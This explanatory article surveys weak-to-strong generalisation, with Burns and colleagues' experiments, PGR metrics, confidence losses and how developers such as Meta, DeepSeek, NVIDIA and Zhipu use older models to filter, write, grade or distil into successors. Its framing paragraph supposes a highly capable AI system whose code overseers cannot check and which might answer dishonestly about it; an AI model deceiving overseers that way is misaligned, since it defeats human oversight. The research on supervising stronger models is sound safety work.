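# Weak-to-strong generalisation and distillation from an older model into its successor

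## What is weak-to-strong generalisation, and how does it bear on successive model generations?

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns a task from the outputs of a less capable model and becomes better at the task than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were interested in it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and having a small model supervise a large one offered a way to study that problem early. The same arrangement has since found a more everyday use in building new models, because a company usually has an older model whose outputs can help train the new one.

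### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion parameters.

Training has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pretraining, as feeding a model huge amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of information. This takes a great deal of computing power and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for anything else. Burns and colleagues note that even the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions.

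Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model that will read scans. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less likely. The reward can come from human raters, which is the method behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, or from a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code to see whether it works.

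Another model can supply the examples or ratings instead of humans. This model is called the teacher, or in many papers the supervisor, and the model being trained is called the student. Usually the teacher's parameters stay fixed while the student's are updated.

A teacher's output can be a hard label, which is a single answer, or a full probability distribution over possible next tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the hard label would be "Canberra", while a distribution might put 80% on "Canberra", 12% on "Sydney", 3% on "Melbourne" and the rest on thousands of other tokens. Ordinary pretraining uses hard labels. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, call this kind of target "one-hot", because it puts all the probability on the token that came next in the text. The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*)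 is the probability the student gave to that token *x*.

When the target is a teacher's full distribution *q*, the usual loss is the KL divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It measures how far the student's distribution *p* is from *q*, and is zero only when the two are equal.

### Distillation from a large model into a small one

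Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher's outputs, and for most of its history the teacher was the bigger and better model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to get the benefit of a very large network, or of many networks averaged together, without the computation needed to run it for large numbers of users. Their idea was that the probabilities a good network assigns to wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. Those ratios, which hard labels leave out, contain much of what the large network has learned about how things resemble one another.

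The interesting probabilities are often tiny. A network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and numbers that small barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the distribution. A network computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*), where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising *T* flattens the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 gets a little over a third as much.

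Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made only 74. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting that made it predict "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

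The aim of this work was to lose as little as possible between teacher and student, so a student that reproduced its teacher's behaviour exactly would have been a complete success.

### When the teacher is the weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a small model teaches a large one. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, from November 2025, describes this as "reverse distillation". Exact reproduction of the teacher is a failure here, because it would leave unused whatever the large model could do beyond its teacher. Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak model's supervision can bring out the full capabilities of a much stronger one, and they contrasted two expectations.

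One possibility is that the student copies the teacher, errors included. Training pushes the student to agree with the labels, with no separate signal for which ones are wrong. A large model also has enough capacity to learn a small model's habits. The intuition in the forum post is that if the strong model can represent everything the weak model can and more, then with enough of the weak model's data it should settle on imitating the weak model. For example, if a small model misreads sarcasm and labels sarcastic film reviews as favourable, a large model trained on those labels could learn that sarcastic reviews count as favourable, even if it understands sarcasm well.

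The other expectation is that the labels draw out what the student already knows, which is called elicitation, rather than teach it something new. The student has probably seen the task in some form during pretraining. Burns and colleagues give the example that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. On this view, the weak teacher only has to convey which task it is setting, and mostly correct labels may be enough for that. The forum post compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos, who can't predict the typos and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

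Both expectations are reasonable, and which one comes true in a given case depends on whether the student already has the ability and whether the teacher's mistakes are regular enough to learn. Scattered mistakes are hard to imitate and tend to average out, but a weak model's mistakes cluster on particular kinds of example, such as sarcastic reviews. Burns and colleagues say this clustering makes their problem harder than ordinary label noise. In their experiments, the students regularly outscored their teachers but did not match the same large models trained on correct labels, so both expectations were partly right.

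### A human, a small model or a predecessor as teacher

The phrase "weak-to-strong" now covers three situations with different teachers and purposes, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The original worry was about people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to such a system. If it produced a million lines of intricate code, its human overseers could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, or whether the system was answering honestly when they asked about it. They would have no correct answers to compare its work with, and they would want training to produce a system that follows their intentions even in cases they can't check, not just one that scores well on a test.

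Burns and colleagues built their experiment to represent that situation, with a weak model in place of the weak human. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a large base model on those labels. Unlike the human overseers in the scenario above, the experimenters have the correct answers, which they withhold from the large model and use to check whether it outperformed the small one. The method works with any pair of models on any task with known answers, and it is quick and fairly cheap because it needs no human volunteers. Burns and colleagues presented it as an analogy and listed ways it fails, including that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than today's large models find the errors of small ones.

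When an older model trains its successor, the weak teacher is the actual supervisor rather than a stand-in for one. The developer has already paid to train the older model and would like to avoid repeating all of that expense. Burns and colleagues noted in passing that a way to align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision would be convenient straight away. Later work focuses on this use. Lu and Liu, citing Burns and colleagues, observe that the best available teacher for a frontier model often comes from the previous generation. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, study what they call successive model transfer, in which a post-trained model from one generation supervises a larger one from the next. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, are drawn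 to the approach because reinforcement learning costs less on a small model, so a developer could run it there and transfer the gains to a larger one.

At least one leading developer already uses models to supervise the training of a newer one. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Park and colleagues describe those supervisors as earlier models. "Supervising" could mean grading a new model's answers or writing answers for it to copy, so the announcement is evidence that the practice exists but little evidence about distillation in particular.

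In the basic experiment by Burns and colleagues, the large model had only the weak teacher's labels to learn the task from. A developer training a successor has no reason to accept that limit. Lu and Liu generally let their students learn from the real next token as well as from the teacher's probabilities. In the main method of Park and colleagues, a verifier checks the student's answers, and the teacher only influences how strongly the student responds to the verifier's verdict. If a student does well in such a set-up, the older model may have added something useful to other, sounder sources of training, but the result doesn't show that a weak teacher would have been enough alone. Human overseers of a very capable system might have no sounder source to add to their own supervision.

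The experiments on succession also use stand-ins for real model generations. Park and colleagues used smaller and larger models from the same family, such as the 4B and 8B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. This helps isolate the effect of size, but it leaves out most of the other changes between real generations.

### What "weaker" means

A teacher can be weaker than its student by having fewer parameters, less training compute, or a lower score on the task. In the original experiments, by Burns and colleagues, these differences mostly occurred together. The models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the smaller ones did worse.

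In successive model generations, the teacher can be weaker than the student by size but stronger by score, especially when the teacher has been through post-training and the student hasn't. Park and colleagues took a 4B base model and used reinforcement learning on four kinds of logic and arithmetic puzzle to produce a specialist teacher for each. The teachers averaged 44.65 out of 100, while the intended student, an 8B base model, averaged 5.04 before any such training. On "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver must work out who is lying, the teacher scored 57.5 and the student 11.

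The student's score of 5.04 is a poor guide to what it could do. Reinforcement learning with no teacher brought the 8B model to an average of 41.81 across five checkpoints during training. This is why Burns and colleagues measure against the score a large model reaches after training on correct labels, which they call the strong ceiling, instead of its score before training. A "stronger" student in this sense is one that can reach a higher score with training, whatever it scores now.

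A larger model may also have been trained with less compute than a smaller one. Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a small model with a long training run can use more of it than a large model with a short one. Lu and Liu trained a 0.7B model on 300 billion tokens and an 8B model on 10 billion, which by that rule gives the small model about 2.6 times the compute. The small model performed slightly better. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.5 against 12.8 for the 8B model, and its average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 40.1% against 39.4%.

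Feng and colleagues faced the same ambiguity within a single set of experiments. They passed the gains of two 1.5B teachers to a 7B student and tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One teacher scored 51.3 to the student's 56.7, so it was weaker in both size and score. The other scored 72.5, well above the student's 56.3 in that comparison, and Feng and colleagues were careful not to present it as a strict case of a weaker teacher.

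## When is an older, weaker model the best available teacher?

An older model is the best available teacher when no stronger model exists yet, or when the developer can't use the ones that do. A company trying to build the world's strongest model is in this position almost by definition, since the best model it already has is usually the one it is about to replace.

The new model also can't help choose its own pretraining text, because the developer has to choose it before pretraining begins. Post-training data may be needed early too. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA worked on post-training in parallel with pretraining, which meant starting with examples from an existing model. The older model may have been trained with far less compute than the new one. Meta used Llama 2 to help select the training text for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)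 reports that the largest Llama 3 used almost 50 times as much pretraining compute as the largest Llama 2.

### Where a stronger teacher can come from

Sometimes the developer has a larger model that it hasn't released. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes distilling the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, an unreleased model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. The larger model still lacks a stronger teacher, since Behemoth was Meta's most powerful model so far and had no larger Llama to learn from.

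A specialist can be a stronger teacher within its own domain, even if it is no better at anything else. While developing Llama 3, Meta branched off a copy of the model partway through pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. This code expert then helped write coding examples for the main model.

The stronger teacher can also be a competitor's model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write examples of a model working at a computer's command line, because it scored well on a benchmark of that skill. Licences narrow the choice of teacher, and NVIDIA picked Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B as the first teacher for Nemotron-4 partly because its licence was permissive. A competitor's model can also become a teacher by accident. DeepSeek pretrained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books,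 but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

A developer without any of these can still use its older model in four ways: to filter training data, write example answers, grade answers, and supply token probabilities. These differ mainly in how much information from the older model reaches the successor. Filtering provides one score per document, and grading provides one verdict per answer. A written answer provides every word. Token probabilities provide far more, because they also cover all the tokens the older model did not choose. Answers in Llama 3's fine-tuning data averaged about 310 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so the full probabilities for an answer of that length come to about 40 million numbers.

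### Filtering the successor's training data

Meta's use of Llama 2 to select training data for Llama 3 is a well-documented example. The team collected web documents, wrote a description of the quality it wanted, and had the chat version of Llama 2 label whether each document met it. Running Llama 2 over the whole web would have been slow and expensive, so the team trained DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model, on these labels and used it to score the documents. Two more classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's labels, picked out pages containing code or mathematical reasoning, and a Llama 2-based classifier ranked non-English text.

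When Llama 2 judged pages for Llama 3's training data, it wrote nothing for Llama 3 to imitate. If it misjudged a page, Llama 3 missed a good page or trained on a bad one, but did not learn to make the same mistake. Judging a page is also easier than writing a good one, which may be why Meta (2024) found earlier Llama models "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data".

*Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (2024) measured the value of this kind of filter. The researchers had a language model grade documents, trained a classifier on the grades, and used the classifier to discard 75% of an already heavily filtered corpus. Models trained on the remaining quarter matched the quality of models trained on the full corpus, with at most 70% of the compute. More capable graders gave better results, so a developer who relies on an older model probably loses some of the benefit.

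Strict filters also discard a lot of usable text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA point out that filtering removed 90% of the data from two well-known datasets, leaving them poorly suited to training runs as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relaxed some older filtering rules and had a model rephrase some of the text. An 8B model trained on a high-quality part of the resulting dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than one trained on DCLM, one of the two earlier datasets. The gain came from the whole recipe, so it is unclear how much the classifiers contributed.

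An older model's failures can also help select training problems. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes choosing maths and science problems for reinforcement learning that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never. Because a problem that no model can solve may be broken, the developers also required that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve it. GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, against GLM-4.7's 42. It also had a larger training budget and a new architecture, so it is unclear how much the choice of problems contributed.

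For Llama 4, Meta had Llama models tag fine-tuning examples that were too easy, then used the tags to remove more than half of Maverick's data. It removed 95% of the fine-tuning data for the much larger Behemoth.

### Writing example answers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5 (236 billion parameters), to help train its successor, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). V2.5 wrote example answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat answers, V3 scored 85.5 and V2.5 scored 76.2. Training on V2.5's answers therefore did not hold V3 to V2.5's level. But V3 also had a stronger base model and its own reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much those answers helped.

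For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek's internal version of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was a better teacher than V2.5. R1's answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, and often contained unnecessary reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained an intermediate expert for each domain on both R1's answers and more conventional ones, until the expert checked its work as R1 did but wrote more concisely. DeepSeek then sampled many answers from the experts and kept the good ones to train V3.

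DeepSeek measured the effect of this data on V2.5, not on V3. V2.5's score rose from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 74.6 to 83.2 on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. Its average answer on MATH-500 also nearly doubled in length, from 769 tokens to 1,510. This is good evidence that a reasoning specialist can teach a general model, but it doesn't show whether a weaker model can, because the specialist was ahead in the skills it taught. R1 also wasn't simply V3's predecessor, since each model contributed to the other. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model and reused V3's fine-tuning data for tasks that don't need reasoning.

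NVIDIA deliberately used a weaker teacher when fine-tuning Nemotron-4 340B, in a procedure it called "iterative weak-to-strong alignment" and said was inspired by the experiments of Burns and colleagues. "Weak" meant scoring lower on a combination of benchmarks, regardless of model size. In the first round, NVIDIA fine-tuned an early checkpoint of the 340B model on data generated by Mixtral. The fine-tuned checkpoint outperformed Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it in the second round to generate better data for a later checkpoint. NVIDIA concluded that the teacher's ability does not limit the student's.

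That conclusion fits the results, but the procedure wasn't a clean test of it. NVIDIA's checkpoint was better than Mixtral's own base model even before fine-tuning. NVIDIA gave no scores for the separate rounds, so outsiders can't tell how far each student surpassed its teacher. The older models were also not the only source of supervision. Models generated over 98% of the post-training data, but NVIDIA also used about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half of them went into training a reward model, a model that scores answers, which NVIDIA built on the 340B base model and used to filter out poor dialogues. The results therefore don't show how well the older models would have taught without a stronger model filtering their data.

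Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that editing a teacher's examples matters a lot. The 8B and 70B models improved greatly at coding when trained on examples from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405B model on its own examples didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran each program the model wrote through a parser and a set of tests, returned the error messages when something failed, and kept only the dialogues that ended with working code. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The checks gave the 405B model information that its own unchecked answers did not contain. Developers could use the same kind of check on code that a previous-generation model writes to train its successor.

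A weaker teacher is also less of a problem when it writes from source documents. NVIDIA had smaller Qwen3 models write some of the pretraining text for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters. A 30B Qwen3 model turned factual statements from Wikipedia-based articles into questions, and a 235B one wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. The documents supplied the facts, so the Qwen models had to read and rewrite well but didn't need more knowledge than the student.

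NVIDIA tested some of this data on checkpoints of the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. Adding the factual questions raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA trivia test from 40.2% to 50.2%. The legal datasets, only some of which involved Qwen models, raised average accuracy on the LegalBench test from 64.6% to 74.7%. Nano is no larger than the Qwen models that wrote the text, so these tests don't measure how much the same text helped a 550-billion-parameter student.

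Developers disagree about how much model-written text to use. Zhipu took care to keep AI-generated documents out of GLM-5's maths and science pretraining text. For part of GLM-5's post-training, it also used answers written by human experts, because training only on models' answers tended to produce wordy, formulaic writing that people recognise as a model's.

### Grading and comparing answers

A grader can approve answers it couldn't write itself. The student writes the answers, so training can in principle reward one better than any the grader could produce. On the face of it, this makes grading a good job for a weaker model.

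But the grader still has to recognise a good answer. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give coding examples one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the examples that earned both. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because this removed too many of the hardest problems, and Meta had to revise some of the answers to difficult problems until they passed. Any strict grader could cause this, but the risk seems greater with a weaker one, because a successor has the most to gain from hard problems and an older model's marks are least reliable on them.

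NVIDIA found a related limit with Nemotron-4. In early rounds, a language model compared pairs of answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and NVIDIA kept only the verdicts that agreed. On a set of deliberately close pairs, language-model judges picked the better answer 54% of the time on average, little better than chance. NVIDIA's reward model was right 87% of the time, and the company switched to it.

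That reward model was a version of the new model, not an older one. DeepSeek similarly built V3's reward model from a fine-tuned checkpoint of V3, and it had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions by voting. On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, V3 scored 87.0 without voting and 89.6 with six votes. Once the new base model exists, a developer can turn it into a grader with about 10,000 human-annotated examples, as NVIDIA did. The previous generation is therefore probably needed for less grading than one might expect.

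### Supplying token probabilities

The familiar form of distillation is from a large model to a smaller one of the same generation. Meta pretrained Llama 4 Maverick on both real text and the probabilities of the larger Llama 4 Behemoth, changing their relative weight as training went on, and reported substantial improvements in quality. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the smaller Qwen3 models as another example, in which larger Qwen models correct text that the smaller ones write. In both families, the teacher is more capable than the student, which takes less compute to run.

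Developers now also use token probabilities late in post-training, with an earlier version of the student as the teacher. GLM-5 went through successive stages of reinforcement learning, and each one risked damaging skills learned in the stages before. Zhipu added a final stage in which the model wrote answers and its earlier checkpoints scored each token. The training signal was log(*q*/*p*), where *q* is the probability the earlier checkpoint gave the token and *p* is the probability the current model gave it. If the current model gave a token 10% and the checkpoint gave it 40%, the signal is about +1.4 and training makes the token more likely. If the checkpoint gave it only 2%, the signal is about −1.6 and training makes it less likely.

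This takes less compute per problem than ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhipu sampled 32 answers to each problem in its main reasoning stage so that it could compare them, but needed only one in the final stage. The survey describes a teacher of this kind as "a memory of a previous training stage". The teacher may be weaker than the student overall, but the student only needs to recover the skill that the teacher still has.

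The same technique can merge several specialists into one model. The survey describes DeepSeek-V4 as learning from multiple expert teachers, using probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas GLM-5 used only those for the token actually written. Park and colleagues cite reports by the Kimi and Xiaomi teams for the same general method. NVIDIA also used it for Nemotron 3.5 Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that more training against the teachers was not always better, as some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA split the training into two stages, putting the skills that improved quickly and then regressed mostly in the first and the slower ones in the second.

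None of these cases involves a finished older model supplying token probabilities to a larger successor. The evidence that this would be useful comes from research papers. When Lu and Liu mention previous-generation teachers, they cite Burns and colleagues, whose paper reports experiments rather than how a company trained a product. Park and colleagues cite developers' reports, but these are about improving reasoning and merging specialist models. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra is too vague to count as a case. By contrast, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu have documented using a previous-generation model to filter data or write answers.

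Token probabilities might be harder to pass between generations for practical reasons. The older model has to process all the text the successor learns from, whereas if it is used as a filter, a small classifier can be trained on its judgements and do the filtering instead. The two models also need matching vocabularies, because the KL divergence compares their probabilities token by token. Meta replaced Llama 2's vocabulary when it built Llama 3, and the new one averages about 3.9 characters of English per token, compared with 3.2 for the old one. Llama 2 could still label web pages for Llama 3, but its token probabilities would have had to be converted to the new vocabulary.

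## How much of a strong model's ability can a weak teacher draw out?

In experiments so far, weak teachers have drawn out between almost none and nearly all of a stronger model's extra ability, depending on the task and training method.

### The original experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues split the training examples in half. They trained the teacher on correct answers to the first half, then used it to label the second half for the student. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and used its performance as the strong ceiling.

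Burns and colleagues tried many pairings of teacher and student, all from the GPT-4 family, and GPT-4 itself was the largest model.

The 22 language tasks were public datasets on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and common sense. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The teacher's label was a probability, such as a 70% chance that a review was favourable.

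In the chess task, a model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then chose moves for 50,000 more, and the student trained on those puzzles and the teacher's moves. The models had already learned some chess from their pretraining text, which included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The data came from OpenAI's work on ChatGPT. This task is the closest to how developers align models in practice, since they use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning.

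One objection to the design is that a developer who has correct answers to train the teacher could use them to train the large model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore proposes the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with the same large model fine-tuned directly on the few correct labels. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would do better, and spend less, by skipping the teacher. The objection is weaker when the teacher represents human overseers, because the correct answers then represent whatever made the overseers competent, and nobody can give that to the student directly.

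### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues report their results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (strong ceiling − teacher score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the strong ceiling is 80. The PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student closed half the gap between its teacher's score and its own best score. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0, and one that scored 58 would have a PGR of −0.1.

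A teacher at 78, a student at 79 and a ceiling of 80 also give a PGR of 0.5, but here the figure means little. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A one-point change in the student's score would move the PGR to 0 or 1, compared with 0.45 or 0.55 in the first example. Even if the scores were exact, the student would have beaten its teacher by only one point.

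PGR stops being meaningful when the teacher outscores the strong ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out. This could easily happen with a previous-generation teacher that has been through post-training. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, for example, the 4B specialist teachers averaged 44.65, while the 8B student reached 41.81 without a teacher. With 41.81 as the ceiling, a student that reached 46 would have a PGR of about −0.5, even though it beat both the teachers' average and the ceiling.

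PGR also counts ability the student already had as a gain from the teacher. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a 1B model from the OLMo2 family to teach a 13B one, and tested both on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The teacher averaged 43.1, and the student averaged 73.8 before any teaching. Training on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7, while training on correct answers raised it to 81.2. That gives a PGR of 0.83, but the student's score before teaching already corresponds to a PGR of 0.81.

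Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's score. By this measure, the teacher's labels recovered only 12% of the improvement that correct answers would have brought. PGR is more natural for asking whether a system can end up much better than its overseer, but the gain over the untrained student matters more to a developer deciding whether an older model is worth using as a teacher.

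### Results by task

When Burns and colleagues simply fine-tuned students on their teachers' labels, the students outscored the teachers in almost every pairing, though by very different margins.

On the language tasks, even very weak teachers recovered more than 20% of the gap for students with far more compute. PGR rose with both teacher size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging for human oversight because it means a wider gap in ability did not by itself make the supervision less useful.

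But these abilities may have been easy to draw out. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also prompted the models with five correctly answered examples instead of fine-tuning them. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as after fine-tuning on correct answers, so the teacher may have had little left to convey.

The chess results were worse. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but for any given teacher it fell as the student got larger. When the teacher was much weaker, fine-tuning even left some students worse at chess than they had been before it. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped on chess but did little for the other tasks.

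On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. Accuracy on this task ranged from about 60% to 72% across all the models, so 10% of the gap was at most about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues could not explain why students recovered so much less of the gap here than on the language tasks. They concluded that training on human feedback may scale poorly to systems more capable than people unless researchers find better methods.

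### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues tried to weaken the pull towards the teacher's mistakes by adding a second term to the student's loss, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the student's probability of "yes", *q* the teacher's, and *h* the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The loss is

*L* = (1 − *λ*) · CE(*p*, *q*) + *λ* · CE(*p*, *h*)

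where CE(*p*, *t*) = −*t* log *p* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*) is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when *p* equals the target *t*. The weight *λ* controls how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards one blended target, (1 − *λ*)*q* + *λh*.

A teacher might wrongly give a sarcastic film review a 70% chance of being favourable, while the student gives it 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 70%. With *λ* at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded to 0, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. The student moves only slightly and still classes the review as unfavourable.

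The extra term protects the student's mistakes in the same way, so it helps only if the student is usually right when its answer differs from the teacher's. This is presumably why Burns and colleagues introduced it gradually. They raised *λ* from zero over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, which gave the student time to learn the task before its own predictions carried much weight.

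They also set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which builds in the knowledge that half the correct answers were "yes". This made little difference in most cases, but a real overseer might not have that information, and the method is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher supervised the largest student. It brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level with a teacher only at GPT-2's level. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on some datasets it didn't help or made results worse.

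Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against correct answers during development, which risked tuning the methods to the test. To limit this risk, they excluded GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from these checks.

### Preparing the student for the task

For reward modelling, the most successful legitimate change was generative fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues applied before the student saw any labels. They trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies, without indicating which replies people had preferred. This was intended to make the qualities of a reply more prominent in the student's internal representations, so that training on weak labels could draw them out more easily.

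The extra step also raised the strong ceiling, so Burns and colleagues compared each student with a ceiling model that had been through the same preparation. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It reached 30 to 40% when they also used correct answers to stop training at the best point. Stopping this way is useful as a diagnostic, but it can't be done without the correct answers.

Some of the benefit may have come from the conversations themselves. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student read better work than its teacher could have produced. A developer training a successor would often have such text too, but the gain then isn't entirely due to weak supervision.

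### Tests by other researchers

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the basic experiment with a 0.5B model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series as the teacher and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. Of 25 language datasets, four were too easy to be informative, and the student beat its teacher on the other 21. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's models.

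The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI estimated that the original results would also predict only a small effect for models of these sizes, so the two sets of results don't conflict much. EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, and discarding the labels that looked most suspicious given the student's internal activations, but neither helped consistently.

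A student can also end up worse than its teacher when the teacher labels material unlike its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a student image classifier did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of artificial corruption in ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs. The same could happen when an older model labels newer or harder material for its successor.

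Discarding bad labels can work very well if the developer can identify them reliably. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's internal activations at the end of that answer. They trained it on MMLU questions with known answers, applied it to the teacher's answers on the five other question sets, and kept the answers it rated most highly. With a 0.6B Qwen3 model as the teacher, 98% of the answers they kept were correct.

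With this filter, the 13B OLMo2 student scored 80.9, compared with 74.7 without it and 81.2 with correct answers. The filtered labels did significantly better than correct ones in one of eight teacher-student pairings, and the difference was not significant in five others.

The filter was useful even when it was less accurate. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 1.7B teacher solved only 4.3%, and its 4B student solved 10.9% before training. Reinforcement learning on the teacher's filtered answers raised the student to 22.0%, even though about three in ten of those answers were wrong. Training on correct answers raised it only slightly higher, to 22.9%, and training on the teacher's unfiltered answers raised it to 19.6%.

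These are some of the best results for weak teachers, but they depend on having correct answers to similar questions. The trust function worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer with an older model and plenty of public benchmarks could easily get correct answers to similar questions. Human overseers would need enough tasks of the same kind on which someone could reliably establish when the overseers were right.

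### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 on a preference task much like the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the performance gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, found the method while working largely unsupervised.

The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, was smaller than the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, and came from an earlier generation of the same family. The agents worked on a task where the student had to learn to pick the better of two chat replies. The test questions came partly from the same datasets as the training examples and partly from two other benchmarks.

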